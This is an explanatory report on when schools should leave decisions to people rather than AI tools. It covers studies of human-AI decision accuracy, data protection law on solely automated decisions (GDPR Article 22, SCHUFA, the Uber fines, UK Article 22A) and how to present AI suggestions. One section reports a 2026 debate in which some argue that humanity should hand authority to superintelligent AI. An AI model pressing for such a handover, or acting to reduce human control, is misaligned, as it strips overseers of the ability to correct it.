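Checking whether a student chose answer C takes no interpretation, but judging whether she used evidence well does. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that discretion matters most when goals are ambiguous or conflicting and cases are hard to classify in advance. Even a rule that looks fixed, such as "attendance below 90%", can depend on someone deciding which absences count.

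The word "cannot" matters in the question about knowledge. If the tool lacks a fact only because nobody entered it, the school could enter it, privacy permitting. But a student may tell her form teacher something she would never type into a form.

Answerability depends on timing. A student who disputes her score in a machine-marked exam can usually wait for someone to check it, but a student facing exclusion needs to give her side before she has to leave.

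The answers to these questions determine who decides. The decision-maker should see a suggestion only if it improves her decisions, and the school has to test whether it does.

### Six school decisions

| Decision | What settles it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a practice quiz | The effect is minor and easy to undo | Software |
| Score in a multiple-choice final exam | The effect is serious, but nothing calls for a person beforehand | Software, with a named examiner who can correct it |
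| Mark for an essay that counts towards a final grade | The criteria need interpretation | The teacher |
| Placement in a maths set by test score | A teacher may know why a score is misleading | The teacher |
| Withdrawal of a scholarship when a student's average falls below a fixed minimum | The school owes the student someone answerable beforehand | A named official |
| Exclusion from school | The criteria need interpretation | The head teacher |

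The scholarship decision is the hardest to assign. If the rules allow no exceptions, the official has little to weigh, but she can check the average and hear the student before the money stops. Any one of the last three questions would be enough to give the exclusion decision to a person, because the head teacher must judge how serious the conduct was, may learn that another student provoked it, and owes the family a hearing.

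The National Education Association (NEA), an American teachers' union, uses a list instead of questions. Under the NEA's *Five Principles for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, people's professional judgement must be the primary basis for high-stakes decisions, including:

- employee evaluations
- student assessment, placement, graduation and matriculation
- disciplinary matters
- diagnoses of any kind
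- safety and surveillance

AI analysis may be one factor, but never the only one. The list and the questions lead to the same result for the essay, the maths set and the exclusion. They lead to different results for the multiple-choice exam because the NEA makes no exception for assessments that need no interpretation. A list is easier to apply and harder for a school to argue its way around, but it treats a weekly vocabulary test and a final examination alike unless someone decides which is "high-stakes".

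Two of the NEA's examples show the limits of both methods. A professor at Texas A&M University–Commerce threatened to fail a whole class because an AI detector had wrongly labelled students' work as machine-written. A person made that threat, so assigning the decision to a person would not have prevented it. Nevada used an algorithm to allocate school funding, and the number of students it counted as "at risk" fell from 288,000 to 63,000 in a year. A teacher judging individual cases could not have corrected that, because the problem lay in the state's choice of method.

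### When adding a person makes results worse

Giving a decision to a person can also make it less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper puts the results on a common scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.2 means the average is two points worse.

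On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Combinations lost accuracy in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did better in creation tasks, where people produced something such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although with only 34 such results this gain could be due to chance. Choosing a grade is a decision task, while writing comments on the essay is a creation task.

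Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |

One study suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Its participants could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for choosing when to overrule the AI.

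The benchmark in this research, the better of the person alone and the AI alone, is strict. The experimenters learned which was better by running the experiment, whereas a school has to know in advance. Taking the higher of two measured averages also sets the benchmark slightly too high, because some of the lead will be luck. Where law or principle rules out automation, the relevant comparison is with a person working alone, and people usually did better with the AI's help. The experiments measured performance, but not whether anyone could explain the result to the person affected.

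### Tests with newer AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, chose the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The update includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and has almost no overlap with the earlier studies.

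The update again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had tested the AI alone. It also shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out unusual experiments. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models.

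In experiments, results were better when people and AI did separate parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. If the finding holds, a school might have software check the references in an essay while the teacher judges the argument, instead of having both mark all of it.

An experiment with radiologists helps to explain why combinations of people and AI fall short. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

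The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. This supports asking whether a person can have information the tool cannot, although the gain was small.

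More information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, which is the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent evidence, though it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

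The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The AI detects the same shadow and reports a raised risk. If the radiologist treats this as new evidence and triples the odds again, she gets 9 to 9, or 50%, although the AI's report added no new evidence. A teacher makes the same mistake if she marks an essay down for its clumsy opening and then treats the tool's low mark, which may reflect the same opening, as confirmation.

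In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its value, while the double counting can make decisions worse. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. In marking, the tool would decide the clear cases and the teacher would mark the others without seeing its number. This recommendation concerns accuracy and staff time, and doesn't address who is responsible for the cases the tool decides.

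Other evidence partly supports this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found that they gave the recommendation too little weight. But people's habits change with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the tool was right or simply begun to defer to it. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality would not reveal every missed or falsely detected clot.

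### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They follow wrong suggestions and often make decisions worse when they depart from the software's advice. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

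Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed tools look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, it has the influence that worried the court.

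The rules can also shift blame. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. The chief had chosen to use the system and has admitted that it is wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers who used it.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency first has to justify the tool in writing. It must show that the use is acceptable at all, that the decision doesn't need too much discretion, that the tool is reliable enough for the stakes, and that people make better decisions with it. Showing this last point requires experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who will use the tool. The public or an elected body then reviews this justification and can reject the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts,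 already requires city council approval of this kind for surveillance technology. A school board could review marking software in the same way before buying it.

Defenders of human oversight can answer Green with some of his own evidence. He cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff caught many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool. He also accepts that better procedures could help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's suggestion. The results on bird identification show that people can add a great deal when they are good at the task. Green also describes algorithms as following predetermined rules, which fits a language model less well than a risk score.

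Another answer is that institutional review examines a tool in general, so it can't account for the one student who has written her essay as a dialogue, and someone still has to read that essay. This conflicts with Green's position less than it seems, because he wants agencies to prove that human oversight works, not to abolish it. A single school can't afford the experiments he asks for and would have to rely on tests by its district, an exam board or independent researchers.

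### No tool, a tool, or automation with review

Leaving out the tool makes sense when its suggestions make the decision-maker less accurate, as the AI's uncertain predictions did for the radiologists. Green would also rely on people alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy. Working without the tool takes the most staff time and does nothing about people's own inconsistencies.

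A person and a tool together can make better decisions than either alone, but a school shouldn't assume that they will. Combining them feels like a safe compromise, so it's easy to adopt without testing. In Green's scheme, a trustworthy tool may inform a decision that needs discretion only if research shows that it helps, and until then people decide without it.

Automation with a right to human review costs the least and may be the most accurate when the tool is better than the staff. Its weakness is that people have to ask for the review. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and wrongly rules against 50 students. If one in five of them asks for a review and reviewers correct half of those mistakes, 45 students are still left with the wrong result. Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that a slow review lets the harm continue. For a multiple-choice exam, the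 school can reduce these problems by showing every student her answers and the key, but this would be much harder to do for an exclusion.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about much larger decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are safer.

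Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

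Other executives supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Elon Musk repeated his prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI.

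Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his post, quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, even if autocrats made better decisions, which he doubts. He saw automating particular tasks as a separate matter. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thinks greater autonomy for AI is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. It also reports that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender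 human free will'*).

In the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) separated the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether people should let machines do more work and make more decisions independently. School decisions raise both questions. Scoring a quiz is a task, but a school that excludes a student uses its authority over her, which is closer to governing.

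The comparison with self-driving cars is based on accuracy, so it becomes a stronger argument against human decision-makers as tools improve. Amodei's comparison with autocracy and the argument from accountability don't depend on how often the machine is right.

As software improves, keeping a person accountable for decisions can lead to more avoidable mistakes. Suppose a head teacher makes the wrong decision in six of every 100 exclusion cases, even after a hearing, and software would get four wrong. Keeping the head teacher in charge then means two extra mistakes per 100 cases. If the software improves until it gets only one wrong, the difference rises to five. The student's claim to a hearing is as strong as before, but the school now has more reason to look for a way to meet it with fewer mistakes. For example, the software could propose a decision, and someone with the power to reverse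 it could hear the student before she misses a day of school.

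## What the law counts as a decision made by a person

Even if a school names a person as the decision-maker, the law can treat the decision as made by software. Data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. Courts and regulators look at what the person did with the case, so a job title or a line in a policy is very little evidence of that involvement.

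### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

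The leading interpretation of Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the first judgment on it from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). The court held that the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The court also treated the article as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right, so an organisation can breach it even if no affected person complains.

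There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the affected person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

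Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. EU data protection authorities have rejected the view that a decision falls outside the article just because an employee clicks "confirm" after the software has chosen. In guidelines revised in February 2018, they warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and it has to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

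On that reading, Article 22 can still apply when a teacher skims an essay and accepts the suggested 58. It depends on how much the mark affects the student. The effect is probably too small if the 58 is for a term essay, but probably large enough if she loses a university place because of it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit information agency involved. SCHUFA sells banks a score for each consumer that predicts how likely that person is to repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and bases the score on how people in that group behaved.

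A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

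The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
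2. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so the requirement of automated processing was met.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

The court also argued from the purpose of the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to give an applicant the information she has a right to. SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind the score, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

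Under the judgment, putting a bank employee at the end of the process may not be enough, because the company that produced the credit score may already have made the decision. The court did not ban credit scoring. It left the judges in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law authorised such scores and provided adequate safeguards.

The same reasoning could apply to education. If a university buys admissions scores from a vendor and its staff reject almost everyone who scores below 60, the vendor's score would probably count as the decision, even if a member of staff signs every rejection letter.

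Verfassungsblog points out that the same credit score can be a decision when one bank relies on it alone and information when another weighs it with other evidence. This creates a practical difficulty, because the credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, and it may not know then how its customers will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision.

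A lender's frequent agreement with a score also proves little about how strongly the lender draws on it, and the same is true of a teacher's agreement with a marking tool. The Court of Justice avoided this problem because it accepted the Wiesbaden court's findings about banks, but other courts may not have such findings.

Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other scoring systems. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists a September 2025 Austrian ruling that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful, and an August 2026 Berlin judgment that upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

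### The Uber and Ola cases

In the SCHUFA case, one company produced the score and another refused the loan. Uber ran the software and blocked the drivers itself, and the Dutch data protection authority found that no person had been involved.

In 2020 a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

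The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). In August 2026, it ruled on automated disconnections and fined Uber €824,990,000. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings. It suspended some accounts on suspicion of fraud, such as making an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The authority found that low ratings also led to temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. It classed all of these as solely automated decisions because there was, as the CNIL describes it, a "complete absence of human intervention". A driver with a blocked account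 could not earn money through Uber, so the effect was significant.

The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, a breach of Article 13. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first.

Uber, however, says that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, including for low ratings. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says it stopped the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

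These answers raise different questions for the courts. Whether a person reviewed the permanent deactivations is a question of fact that records could settle. Uber reportedly defends the temporary suspensions as short, which does not show that a person was involved. A court would have to judge how long someone must be unable to work before the effect is significant. A few days might be enough for a driver who pays rent from each week's fares.

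Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it does not include everyone affected. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, and Uber's fine comes to about 1.85%.

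Uber has appealed. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* recorded that there was no final court decision. The amount could still fall, because companies often get large European fines reduced or overturned after years of appeals.

An earlier Uber case is more useful to an organisation whose staff review its software's output. Drivers sued Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the appeal court rejected it in April 2023, finding on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act. In a parallel ruling, the court found largely for drivers of another ride-hailing company, Ola, in a dispute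 over automated processes such as fraud scores and deductions from pay.

Uber then failed to give the drivers the information the court had ordered. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

In 2026, the regulator found that nobody had looked at the cases. The 2023 appeal court case involved employees who took part but whose reviews did not count in law. A school is more likely to have the second problem, because a teacher is usually involved somewhere in the process.

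### The UK's Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

UK law used to prohibit significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions. It now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity.

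The new law also puts the ban on token involvement into the definition. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out its reading of these words in draft guidance published on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

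- review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO says the list is not exhaustive and wants people to apply it every time they make a decision about someone. A teacher could meet some criteria permanently, such as having authority and training, but she has to meet others again with each essay.

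The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it. A right of appeal therefore does not turn an automated decision into a human one, even if an excellent examiner hears the appeal. The people who designed the system do not make the decision human either, because they designed it long before anyone used it to judge this student.

Spot checks fall short because the decisions nobody checks remain solely automated. If a tool marks every essay and teachers reread one in five, four in five students still have a mark that no person considered. The checks may be a good way to find out how accurate the tool is. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved.

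In one of its examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. In another, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit, and there is no meaningful involvement because a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the limit.

Some automated results follow from a decision a person has already made, and the system makes no decision of its own. For example, a business may choose which payment cards to accept and have software apply that rule without assessing the customer. But software does make a decision when it uses someone's rental history, ratings and behaviour to determine whether they can rent an expensive property. By this reasoning, a fixed pass mark is closer to the card rule, and software that marks essays is closer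 to the rental software.

The ICO lists the awarding of grades among the things to consider when judging whether an effect is significant. It also notes that children may be affected by decisions that would matter little to other people.

The draft was not final by late November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO consultation page, 2026), and the ICO's publication plan schedules the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, as did Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* later that month. The wording of the five criteria may therefore change, but they show how the regulator reads the law.

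Regulations in force since May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) reports that the ICO had not yet issued the code in November and was collecting evidence on AI agents to inform it.

### One hiring round, two kinds of decision

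On the day it published the draft, the ICO also reported on how employers use automated recruitment tools. It had contacted more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most believed the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

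In the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and gives a manager a copy of their answers. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject them.

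One hiring round can therefore contain both kinds of decision. Suppose 300 people apply, and the tool rates 40 green, 80 amber and 180 red. If the manager properly considers the green candidates and half the amber ones, she has made 80 decisions and the tool has made the other 220, although her name is recorded against all 300.

Applicants whom the tool wrongly rates red are the least likely to have a person question their score, though they need it most. A strong applicant with an unusual career who is wrongly rated red never reaches the stage where a person might notice the mistake. The employer will not discover it either, because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

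The report does not establish how common this is. The ICO writes that it "frequently" saw evidence of managers neglecting low scorers but gives no rate, and 30 or so employers cannot represent the whole economy. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they fully automated rejections.

In the ICO's contrasting example, the tool ranks candidates by their interview answers. A recruiter reviews every score, profile and set of answers, consults other evidence such as CVs, and decides about each candidate. Even if she rejects the same people, the decisions are hers because she considered each case and could have chosen differently.

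The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in every candidate's case or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. The second option may be more honest for an employer with thousands of applicants and two recruiters. In the EU, an employer choosing it would also have to fit within one of the exceptions to Article 22.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of certain "high-risk" systems even when a person clearly takes the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, depends on whether a person took a particular decision.

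In education, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that:

- determine admission or assign people to schools and courses
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assess what level of education someone should receive or will be able to access
- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The marking tool that suggested 58 evaluates a learning outcome, so it belongs on this list. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

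Article 14 mainly governs how the provider builds the system. The design must let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

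Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. A school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell students when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, explaining the errors beforehand reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A provider could put a warning about automation bias on every screen without getting teachers to read more essays. The duties to provide competence, authority and support may help more, depending on how much time a school allows.

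Compliance with either the AI Act or the GDPR does not guarantee compliance with the other. A school might train its teacher well and use a marking tool with clear explanations and a prominent override button, as Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require. If the teacher accepts every mark unread, the marks may still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for education and the other listed uses. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the same tools.

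The Commission has also proposed changing Article 22, in a separate part of the same package, known as the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. An organisation could rely on the contract condition even if a person could have made the decision instead. This was still a proposal in August 2026. It would make solely automated decisions easier to justify, but a token review would still not count as a human decision.

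### California's definition

California gives the most compact definition of human involvement, in regulations that its privacy agency completed in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, she must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
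- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The rules apply to significant decisions, including decisions about hiring, lending, admission to a course, academic credentials, suspension and expulsion. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The underlying privacy law covers larger for-profit businesses, so it does not apply to public schools, though it can apply to a private college or a company that sells courses.

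California's definition is close to the ICO's criteria but puts less emphasis on timing and on whether the review has an actual impact. It is also narrower than the SCHUFA judgment in one respect, because the agency dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. A Californian lender can therefore give a score great weight and stay outside the rules, as long as a trained employee with authority analyses the score and the rest of the file.

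### Applying the test to three managers

Three managers use the same tool, which scores job applicants for suitability. All three have been trained on it and have full authority to overrule it. The first reads each applicant's file along with the score. The second clicks through a ranked list of applicants, accepting the top ten and rejecting the others. The third reads files carefully but receives only those that score above 70, because the software rejects everyone else.

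The third manager's case depends on what the cut-off measures. If the software removed applicants who lacked a legally required driving licence, it would be applying a simple rule that a person had set, like the shop that accepts only certain cards. But a suitability score involves evaluating the applicant, so setting the cut-off at 70 in advance does not make a person the decision-maker for applicants who score below it.

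| Test | Reads each file | Clicks through the ranking | Sees only scores above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she consider the evidence about this applicant? | Yes | No | Above 70, yes; below, no |
| Does she use her authority to judge the case? | Yes, even when she agrees with the tool | No, she only confirms the order | Above 70, yes; below, she has no chance to |
| Is she involved before the decision takes effect? | Yes | Yes, but only as a formality | Above 70, yes; below, no |
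| Is there meaningful human involvement under the EU and UK rules? | Yes | No | Above 70, yes; below, no |
| Is there human involvement under California's definition? | Yes | No | Above 70, yes; below, no |
| Who made the decision? | The manager | The software | The manager above 70; the software below |

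## When and how to show the person the AI's suggestion

Whether a teacher really considers an essay depends partly on when she sees the marking software's suggested mark. The software can show it before she starts reading, after she has entered her own mark, when she asks for it, or only when the two marks disagree.

To compare these arrangements, suppose the teacher needs five minutes to read one essay properly. She would give it 66 if she marked it alone, and the tool suggests 58.

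### Suggestion first

The teacher opens the essay and sees the AI's suggested mark, 58, next to it. She reads as much as she thinks she needs to, then accepts the mark or changes it.

Showing the suggestion first can prevent oversights by drawing her attention to a problem while she is still reading. It also takes the least time, but mostly because she reads less. Reading is most of the work, so if she reads the whole essay before accepting the 58, she saves almost no time.

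Showing a marker the AI's suggested mark of 58 before she sets her own fails if she accepts it without reading the work, or if she reads carefully but anchors on 58 and gives a lower mark than she otherwise would. In both cases, she has no earlier mark of her own to compare the result with.

### Judge-first order

In judge-first order, the decision-maker records a judgement before she sees the suggestion. Researchers call this set-up a judge-advisor system and often use it to study how people take advice. In an experiment described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), each participant went through these steps:

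1. Read a profile of a person.
2. Make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their own confidence from 1 to 7.
3. See the AI's prediction with an explanation, and pick out the features it highlighted, as proof of having read it.
4. Make a final prediction and rate their confidence again.

For example, a teacher would read an essay and enter a mark of 66 with a one-sentence reason. The software would lock that mark, then show her the AI's suggestion of 58. She would reread the passages that might explain the difference and enter a final mark.

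This keeps the 58 from influencing her first reading. If she ends up at 62, she knows she moved four points and can ask herself why. But she has to read every essay in full. Thirty essays take two and a half hours, and if six of the tool's marks differ enough from hers to deserve another three minutes each, using the tool adds 18 minutes. The school can justify that extra time only if it leads to better marking.

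The procedure fails if the first judgement is careless. A teacher in a hurry can type 60 for every essay just to reveal the tool's marks. Asking for a reason makes this harder, because it is hard to write a specific sentence about an essay without reading it. A teacher may also mark each essay honestly but then switch to the tool's mark every time, so that her reading has no effect on the result. Or she may defend the 66 because she has already committed herself to it, even when the tool has found something she missed.

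### Suggestion on request

Here the teacher sees only the essay and a button that reveals the tool's mark. This spares her from seeing a mark she does not want. It may also make her less likely to resist good advice, since people sometimes react against unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. The time this adds depends on how often she asks for the mark.

She will probably ask for the AI's suggestion on the essays she finds difficult, so the arrangement does little to correct her when she confidently misjudges an essay. It also fails if she gets into the habit of clicking the button as soon as each essay opens, because she then sees the suggestion before judging the essay herself. The software can prevent that by keeping the button inactive until she has entered a mark.

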